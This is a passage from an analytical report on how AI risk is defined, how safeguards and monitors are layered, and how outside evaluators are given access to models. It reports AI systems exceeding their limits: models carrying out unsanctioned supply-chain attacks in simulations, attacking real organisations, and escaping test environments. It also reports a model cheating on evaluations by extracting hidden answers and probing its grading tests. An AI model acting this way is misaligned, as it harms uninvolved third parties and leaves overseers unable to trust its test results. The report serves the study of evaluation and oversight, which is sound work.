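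In the same post, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for the model to be released. This is consistent with the Critical rating, because the rating describes the model's ability, while the decision to release it depends on how well OpenAI thinks the safeguards work. But someone who reads only one of the two statements could mistake "Critical" for a forecast of disaster, or conclude from the sentence about safeguards that the model is not very capable.

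A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much capability and risk can differ. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

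These 23 successes are strong evidence of capability under the conditions of the test. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many differences between the test and a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. The network was small and had no real users or cloud identity services. A configuration error also let the models start in a better position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what an assessor of misuse would most want to know.

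Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". AISI similarly noted that a real attacker would have to get past the safeguards, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outpace any security team. Mathur doubts that these barriers would do much to stop an attack. The test cannot show whether he is right, because it included no real attackers or defenders.

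The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which many criminals could afford. This result bears more directly on likelihood, but to estimate a probability, an assessor would also have to know how many criminals would try and how many could get the model without its safeguards.

Developers still have a good reason to use capability thresholds. A laboratory can test what a model does on a set task in a few days, while the frequency of real attacks becomes known only after release, if at all. A capability threshold therefore lets a developer strengthen its protections before anyone is hurt, but it does not distinguish between a model that 100 vetted companies use and the same model on sale to everyone.

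### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk an assessor estimates before accounting for safeguards. Residual risk is the risk "remaining after risk control measures have been implemented", in wording that *AI Risk Management* takes from Guide 51.

To see the difference, suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model for cyberattacks. Without safeguards, 2 per cent would succeed. The safeguards stop 95 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

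Expected successes without safeguards: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 a year

Expected successes with safeguards: 20 × (1 − 0.95) = 1 a year

The first figure measures inherent risk and the second measures residual risk, so an evaluator who reports 20 and a developer who reports 1 may agree on every fact about the model.

An expected figure of 1 is an average, and the number of successful attempts can vary from year to year. If the attempts are independent and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. About one year in four would have two or more successes.

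Residual risk is also very sensitive to the quality of the safeguards. If they stop 90 per cent of successes instead of 95, the expected number doubles to 2, and the harm doubles with it. That five-point difference may be hard to detect in a short test.

The calculation assumes that attackers try only once, but they can rephrase a request and try again. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. The example therefore only illustrates how quickly the chance of success can rise with repeated attempts, even when the refusal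 rate is high.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that accounts for repeated attempts. Automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attacks. The pass rate therefore depends on how many attacks the tester allows. A statement that "the safeguards work 95 per cent of the time" means little unless readers know whether the rate is per request or per determined attacker.

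### Three assessments of one model

Suppose each success in the hypothetical example does $5 million of damage to a victim's property, injures nobody and becomes public. A bank will cancel its valuable contract with the developer after any publicised misuse. Three assessors accept these figures, but each uses a different definition of risk.

| Definition | What the assessor examines | What the assessor reports |
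|---|---|---|
| Guide 51: probability and severity of harm | Expected damage to victims | $100 million a year without safeguards, $5 million with them |
| ISO 31000: effect of uncertainty on objectives | The developer's aim of keeping the contract | High risk: a 63 per cent chance of losing the contract within a year, even with safeguards |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | Whether a single incident could pass 50 people or $1 billion | No catastrophic risk, with or without safeguards |

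All three reports are correct. A minister who read only the summaries might think that the assessors had tested different models, or that one of them was incompetent. Asking the assessors to repeat their tests would not help, because they already agree on the results.

The disagreement could also be reversed. If the bank had no such clause and nobody could trace the attacks to the model, the risk under ISO 31000 might be close to zero, even though the victims would lose just as much. A developer's internal risk register can therefore differ from a regulator's assessment even when both parties are honest.

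A capability threshold would add a fourth answer. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do, so the model's level would stay the same if the number of attempts fell from 1,000 to 10 or if the safeguards became perfect.

### What counts as a safeguard

OpenAI describes its protections for Astra as layers. They work in different ways and at different times:

- Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines harmful requests.
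- Filters, or classifiers, are separate from the model's own refusals and screen what passes through the system. Some of OpenAI's filters examine the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse.
- Monitoring follows behaviour over a longer period. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. Other checks look for abuse offline.
- Account checks change what the system allows according to who is using it. OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts that it considers higher risk, and at first offered advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers.

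The layers overlap. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so this account check works through refusal training. This could affect an evaluation, because an evaluator who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts from an ordinary account might plausibly be flagged, and would then be testing stricter safeguards than most users encounter.

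Different safeguards also address different dangers. OpenAI distinguishes between people misusing a model and a model taking harmful actions on its own. A filter that blocks requests for attack software does little if a user makes a harmless request and the model attacks a system while carrying it out. A monitor of the model's actions may catch that attack, but might miss a user who asks for dangerous information in small, innocent-looking pieces. An evaluator who finds that the safeguards worked therefore has to say which danger they worked against.

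"Safeguard" sometimes also covers security controls, which protect the model from theft or tampering. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints among OpenAI's "enhanced safeguards" for internal work, alongside monitoring for misbehaviour. Encrypting a checkpoint makes it harder to steal but doesn't stop a customer from getting harmful help from the model. A general definition of "safeguard" could reasonably include both security controls and measures that prevent such misuse, since both can reduce the chance of an attack on a hospital. But they need different tests. Access risk, the security risk created by admitting an evaluator, is a separate matter.

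#### What "without safeguards" leaves in place

Safeguards come in layers, so an evaluator can switch off some and leave others running. OpenAI tested Astra's responses to harmful requests without "system-level safeguards", so the model had no filters around it but kept its refusal training. In the jailbreak tests, OpenAI likewise attacked the model directly, and it notes that the results measure only one layer of its protections. For its tests involving users under 18, it left the protections for that age group in place.

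OpenAI put the safeguards in "observation-only mode" when it tested whether models would cheat on very hard tasks. If an evaluator instead puts filters around a helpful-only model, those filters are the only layer being tested.

All these tests can be useful. Testing one layer at a time shows where a failure lies, whereas if a developer tests only the complete system, the filters may mask a decline in its refusal training. But "without safeguards" could describe most of these arrangements, so two results with that label may not be comparable.

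### AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra under a title stating that the model "performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

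AISI tested Astra before its public release and in a simulation, so no live system was at risk. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters built to block this kind of activity, were off. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore measures the model's behaviour without one important layer of protection, not how often the released product would complete such an attack.

Unless the classifiers are measured, all we know is that the full system's rate could be almost anything up to that figure. It would be about 1.5 per cent if the classifiers stopped 95 per cent of the attacks, as in the hypothetical example, and 14.6 per cent if they stopped half. Neither rate would measure real-world risk, because AISI designed the simulation to reveal this behaviour and ordinary tasks may rarely provoke it.

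AISI had good reasons for turning the filters off. A good result with the filters on would not show what the model might do without them. AISI had also turned them off in an earlier test, and OpenAI explained that the purpose was "to measure underlying capability". AISI wrote of that test that it wanted to find out what the models can do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

An evaluation needs to state which safeguards were active, but that does not fully explain its results. OpenAI also tested, without production safeguards, whether models would try to break into the security infrastructure around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra therefore behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's, although the cyber safeguards were inactive in both.

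The most likely reason is that the tests put the models in different situations. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission to attack. An automated reply left the decision to the model, and Astra sometimes treated that as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI had already revised the system card on 9 September to add a similar caution about its own results, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

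TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy test by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about residual risk, but it does not address AISI's finding about capability.

### Why risk is hard to define

Better drafting would remove some of the confusion. For example, a standard could require every report to state its definition of risk and list the active safeguards. Other difficulties would remain even if everyone used the same words.

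The gravest harms have no track record from which to estimate their probability. An insurer can price car accidents because there are millions of them. Suppose five years pass without a catastrophe involving an AI model. If the probability of one is *p* each year, the chance of five quiet years is (1 − *p*)⁵, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 45 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, five quiet years cannot rule out a yearly probability of 45 per cent. Twenty quiet years would only lower the limit to about 14 per cent. Few people would believe figures this high, but they base that judgement on what they know about models and attackers, because the record is too short.

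Even that calculation assumes the probability stays the same. Developers replace their models every few months, so we can learn little about the next model from a quiet year with an old one. Attackers and defenders also react to what they learn. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh urged British organisations to take services off the internet if they didn't need to be there, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. If they do, the risk from GPT-6.2 Astra will fall without any change to the model, and an evaluator who has only the model can't observe this.

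Dual-use abilities make it hard to decide what to count as risk. When Astra found two unknown flaws during testing, OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain the software. A criminal could have used the same discovery to start an attack. Under ISO 31000, an assessor could include both the benefit and the harm, since effects on objectives can be good. Under Guide 51, the benefit to defenders is not part of the risk, although it may influence whether people accept the risk.

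Safeguards have the same problem, because filters often can't distinguish defenders' requests from attackers'. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that does not seem related to cybersecurity. In the hypothetical example, the safeguards prevent 19 successful attacks a year. Suppose defenders also send 100,000 legitimate requests and the safeguards wrongly block 1 per cent of them. That would interrupt 1,000 pieces of useful work, some of which might also have prevented attacks. A residual risk figure that leaves out this lost work makes the strictest safeguard look best.

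The severity of a harm depends on value judgements. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, without distinguishing between the two, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This equates harm to one person with about $20 million in damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets "severe harm" much higher, at the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No experiment could show which threshold is correct, because each reflects a view of what is bad enough to justify special measures.

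Harms to rights are even harder to put on a scale. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project description from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls this a puzzle in the AI Act. The Act's definition of risk suggests calculation, but its references to fundamental rights introduce a qualitative perspective. The European draft standard gives the example of covert surveillance, which can interfere with people's right to privacy even if they never find out and suffer no other loss. An assessor could count the people affected, but would have no agreed way to compare 10,000 such intrusions with one broken leg.

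Some rights may not fit the usual formula, which combines probability and severity and so allows a small enough chance of almost any harm. *AI Risk Management* describes absolute rights as ones that nobody may limit or infringe under any circumstances. Taken literally, this means that a low probability doesn't make an infringement acceptable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the strictness of the Act's requirements to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk. Assessors could then act without a reliable probability, but they would still have to judge how severe the harm would be.

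The draft standard leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context according to "the current values of society", and requires each provider to set objective criteria for it, but sets no level itself. Two companies could therefore measure the same residual risk in the same way, reach opposite decisions about releasing their products, and both follow the standard.

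## How much risk does letting an evaluator in create?

An outside evaluator might copy a model, tamper with it or let its secrets leak, but developers disclose too few incidents for anyone to say how often this happens. The RUSI report of May 2026 therefore uses expert judgement to rate the security risks of different kinds of access. The cases that became public in 2026 reportedly came from a contractor's login and badly isolated test environments, and the depth of access mattered little.

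### How RUSI mapped the risks

Hurel and colleagues held three virtual workshops between October and December 2025. The first covered the risks, the second how they vary by type of access, and the third how to reduce them. They consulted 39 experts, including developers' staff, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project and makes some of the models it covers.

The study covers access to closed models, before and after release, by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by regulators or law enforcement. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three sources of risk: people who deliberately exploit access, people who make mistakes, and models that misbehave on their own. They focus mainly on the first two.

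They sort the security risks into seven categories:

- Model theft means obtaining a working copy of the model, either by taking its weights or by training an imitation on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor. The change lasts and affects everyone who later uses that model.
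- Safety bypass means getting around the safeguards without changing the model, as a jailbreak does.
- Accidental exposure means that sensitive information gets out through an error or poor protection.
- Credential compromise means that an attacker obtains an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence means that an evaluator's access stays active after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

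These risks can lead to "weaponisation", in which someone uses the model's abilities to do real-world harm, whether or not they got access legitimately.

### What the ratings mean

The Access–Risk Matrix rates types of access against these categories. HIGH means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access meaningfully helps an attacker but is not the main mechanism. LOW means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

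The ratings therefore describe how much a type of access contributes to a threat. They don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do, so a HIGH rating can apply to a threat that almost never occurs. Someone who defines risk as probability combined with severity would need both figures before using the matrix to decide whether an evaluation is worth the risk.

The rows for query access and for write access to the model's internals show how the ratings work.

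| Risk | Query access | Write access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MED: systematic queries can help someone train a copy | MED: someone could take the weights with safety training removed |
| Capability reconstruction | LOW: probing reveals what the model can do | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | HIGH: someone could plant backdoors or remove safety controls |
| Safety bypass | HIGH: patterns in refusals can reveal weak points | HIGH: fine-tuning can undo safety training |
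| Weaponisation | MED: jailbreaks and findings about dangerous abilities may spread | HIGH: someone could trigger a planted backdoor |
| Accidental exposure | LOW: evaluators may reveal weaknesses unintentionally | MED: experimental changes may have unforeseen effects |
| Credential compromise | MED: evaluators' logins may leak | MED: a stolen login may lead to wider privileges |
| Access persistence | MED: long use lets someone accumulate information | HIGH: someone could keep making unauthorised changes |

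Query access has no rating for manipulation because querying a model does not alter it. Read access has a HIGH rating for theft because reading the weights is the most direct way to copy them, while write access has only a MED rating.

Hurel and colleagues find four patterns in the matrix. Every type of access carries some risk, including black-box access. Write access carries the most, while query access and evaluation data carry the least. Credential compromise and access persistence amplify the other threats at every level, so managing logins matters in any evaluation. Training data helps attackers by revealing how the developer built the model, while evaluation data helps them by revealing what the model can do and where its defences fail. Hurel and colleagues use this difference to illustrate how subjective the ratings are.

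### How well the matrix holds up

Counting LOW as 1, MED as 2 and HIGH as 3 and adding up each row gives a rough comparison. Write access scores highest at 18, followed by query access (13), evaluation data (11) and configuration (9). If we instead average only the rated cells, write access is still highest, but the other three are almost level at 1.8 to 1.9. The finding that write access carries the most risk is therefore more reliable than the ranking of query access above the other two.

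The pattern about logins fits the matrix less well. Access persistence has no rating in three of the eight rows. Credential compromise has no rating for environment and scaffolding access, even though that access includes authentication tokens and another table in the report lists credential compromise for it. The report also gives differing counts of access types, so a developer would have to decide which rows apply before using the matrix in a contract.

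The paper calls its ratings indicative and invites others to revise them. Citations in the cells are meant to show how well documented each risk is, but there are none in the rows on evaluation data and computing infrastructure or in the columns on credential compromise and access persistence.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the real-world examples in their report did not involve third-party evaluation. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its models through an ordinary API. The former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets was an insider, and WormGPT, a tool used by criminals, was built on an open model. The example closest to third-party evaluation is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

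The researchers could leak LLaMA because they had copies of it. If a model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator analyses it through an interface, the evaluator has no copy of the weights to leak. Yet the matrix rates the theft risk of read access as HIGH however the developer provides it. Its treatment of write access has a similar problem. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy that nobody else uses cannot plant a backdoor in the public product, but one with write access to the production model might. A more precise matrix would rate the method of delivery along with the type of access.

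### Controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. The table gives examples.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, environments that prevent export | Session logging, staff screening | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging data for distillation |
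| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline for reporting dual-use abilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that prevent data loss | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication, hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
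| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Checks when an evaluation ends | End date for access |

The developer is solely responsible for all technical controls and for the procedural controls against capability reconstruction. It shares responsibility for the contractual controls and the other procedural controls with the evaluator. The table has no row for model manipulation, although that is the danger most specific to write access. Isolated fine-tuning, which the paper lists under safety bypass, would help prevent it.

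Many of these measures are routine in other kinds of security work and would cost a large developer little. Others could weaken the evaluation. A developer that logs every session and reviews the pattern of queries may catch an evaluator trying to copy the model, but it will also see what the evaluator is testing.

### The case for caution and the case for more access

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why developers keep so much about their models secret. Leading models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and anyone who obtains the weights gets the benefit without the expense. Designs are also valuable, since a leaked technique could save a competitor considerable time and money. By one estimate the paper cites, algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given performance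 about every eight months. Training data may contain personal information or expose the developer to copyright claims, and details of safeguards could help attackers defeat them.

Charnock and colleagues describe further risks in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes up security staff time that a developer may not be able to spare.

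They nevertheless consider leaks unlikely and conclude that these problems "can likely be mitigated". Besides offering research APIs, developers could give evaluators accounts that expire automatically and record every file the evaluators open. Evaluators who need to see sensitive documents could read them in a supervised room. Companies in other industries already use such measures for auditors and inspectors.

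That comparison is persuasive for documents and premises, since a bank's auditor also sees secrets that competitors would pay for. It is weaker for the models because a model, unlike a bank's files, could attack a third party's website during the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies often undergo outside assessments voluntarily, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. But those companies chose how much access to give, and their willingness to allow a shallow test is weak evidence about the drawbacks of a deeper one.

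No evaluator is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. But few evaluators, if any, have had the kind of access that would make such a theft easy, so this does not settle how much risk evaluator access creates.

### Protecting the evaluator's secrets as well

The developer is not the only party with something to hide. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", which they define with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let *P*ₑ be what the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*ₘ what the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem exists when both pairs overlap:

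*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need to see activations that the developer considers secret. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, but watching would reveal the test questions.

Evaluators have several reasons to conceal their questions. If the questions enter the training data, a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. A developer that knows the test could also improve its model's score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's use of software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine behaved. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

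Most outside evaluators use an API that the developer runs, so the developer can in principle record everything they send. Some developers offer not to retain certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators receive this option or whether anyone could verify that the developer honours it. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

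One reasonable objection to such secrecy is that a developer who knows the evaluators' method can help them find more. After an early evaluation by METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped uncover more worrying behaviour this way. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would remain more independent.

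#### Enclaves and intermediaries

A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and pass on only what each needs. This would require no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove that it has not logged an evaluator's queries, although Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work aimed at this.

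Secure enclaves are further along. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied biology questions with answers. OpenMined placed both in an enclave, which produced certificates proving that it ran only the code both parties had approved. Anthropic could not see the questions, and AISI could not see the model's weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

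The trial shows that an enclave can protect both sides during a fixed test. Anthropic did see part of AISI's method, because it saw the code that fed the questions to the model. Because both parties had to approve the code, an evaluator who noticed something strange would presumably need new approval to investigate. Bucknall and colleagues note that an early demonstration of the technique was limited to benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. An enclave is therefore better suited to a list of questions than to weeks of improvised testing.

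### Incidents that arose from outside testing

In April 2026 a small online group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group kept using the model, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

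The account comes largely from one person familiar with the matter, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. If it is accurate, the breach is close to what RUSI calls credential compromise, except that the login belonged to an insider. Such a breach requires no access to weights or activations. Restricting logins to approved devices or monitoring for unfamiliar users would do more to prevent it than banning grey-box testing.

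#### The misconfigured test environments

A larger group of incidents involved the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

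In the most serious case by impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

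Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack once it gets online. The count was also too low, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

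Other developers had the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI post about a test in which a fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Meta and Google also disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that the models had not subverted any safeguards. OpenAI's models also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but that failure was different because they escaped from OpenAI's own test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw.

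Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached the systems of its customers, the developers, or leaked their data. The organisations harmed had no part in the tests. None of RUSI's seven categories describes this well. "Accidental exposure" concerns information about the model, and "weaponisation" assumes an adversary. The matrix gives neither category a rating for environment and scaffolding access, which lets a model use tools and reach networks. The proposed controls include security assessments for evaluators but don't specifically cover sealing a test environment off from the internet.

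Restricting evaluators to shallower access would not have prevented these attacks. The models needed only instructions, tools and an open connection, and they were not helpful-only versions. Anthropic had left out the usual filters and monitoring to measure what the models could do. A developer running the same test in its own badly configured environment could do the same damage, so part of the danger comes from testing powerful agents at all.

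#### The model's part in the failure

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view after a longer investigation found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

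The open connection was still a mistake, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the same mistake is more dangerous with some models than with others, and a matrix that considers only human conduct cannot account for that difference.

#### Finding out afterwards

The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but that they disclosed the incidents separately, with Google last. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Irregular later published its own account, but it still did not give the total number of incidents,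 according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* identifies a related gap in contracts, which usually cover the particular test but not the infrastructure it runs on. If an evaluator discovers a fault months later, the client needs to know whether its own tests used the faulty configuration. RUSI's proposed duty to report incidents would help only if the evaluator had kept good enough records to answer that question.

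Anthropic has since set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to review its handling of internet access requests, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Lahav and AISI have both argued that some tests may still need controlled internet access to be realistic. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to investigate the four incidents, including access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

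## What happens to test results when the terms differ?

Two teams can test the same model competently and report very different findings because one had more time, scored the answers differently or ran the model inside different software. In the two largest cases published in 2026, one such choice raised a score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and another made an estimate about 24 times larger. A reader who doesn't know the test conditions could mistake these effects for differences between models.

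### Time and the chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. This would be rare in a test, but a million runs a day in actual use would produce about 1,000 cases. Suppose also that an evaluator can do 150 independent runs a day.

If the behaviour has probability *p* in each run, the chance that one run doesn't show it is 1 − *p*. Independent runs don't influence each other, so these chances multiply, and the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is:

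(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Five days give 750 runs, and 0.999⁷⁵⁰ is about 0.47. The evaluator would miss the behaviour almost half the time.

| Working days | Runs | Chance of seeing nothing | Rates that an empty result rules out, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 47 per cent | Above about 1 in 250 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 22 per cent | Above about 1 in 500 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 5 per cent | Above about 1 in 1,000 |

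An evaluator could truthfully write "we found no evidence of this behaviour" after five days of testing or after twenty. The sentence is much stronger evidence after twenty days, but a reader can't tell how long the testing lasted without the number of runs.

Real evaluations often resemble the top row. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

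But days are only a rough guide to the number of runs. An evaluator asking short questions might complete 3,000 runs in an afternoon, while one testing long tasks might not complete 150 in a day. The formula also holds only if the runs are independent. If an evaluator tries 150 slight rewordings of one prompt, a model that resists the first will probably resist most of the others, so these runs provide less evidence than 150 independent ones would.

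Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for some measurements. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses 70 per cent of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 2,000 of them to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. An evaluator who can see the log-probabilities of the answer options can get the rate from a single query, provided the model answers immediately.

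If the model reasons before answering, its answer depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator still has to sample many chains of thought. Log-probabilities help even less with an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, because it can reach the same harmful result in many different ways.

### Whether cheating counts as success

METR's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day.

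GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

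METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the data it had collected.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

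The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a human 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops the four attempts. The time horizon could therefore be below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

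METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work as set. Counting cheating as success would make more sense for measuring whether the model can reach a goal by any means, including breaking the rules. The choice affects how the model ranks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

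If evaluators agreed on one rule, their figures would be comparable but still imprecise. Even under METR's usual rule, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. METR also believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same rule could still get different rates. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

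### What the surrounding software adds

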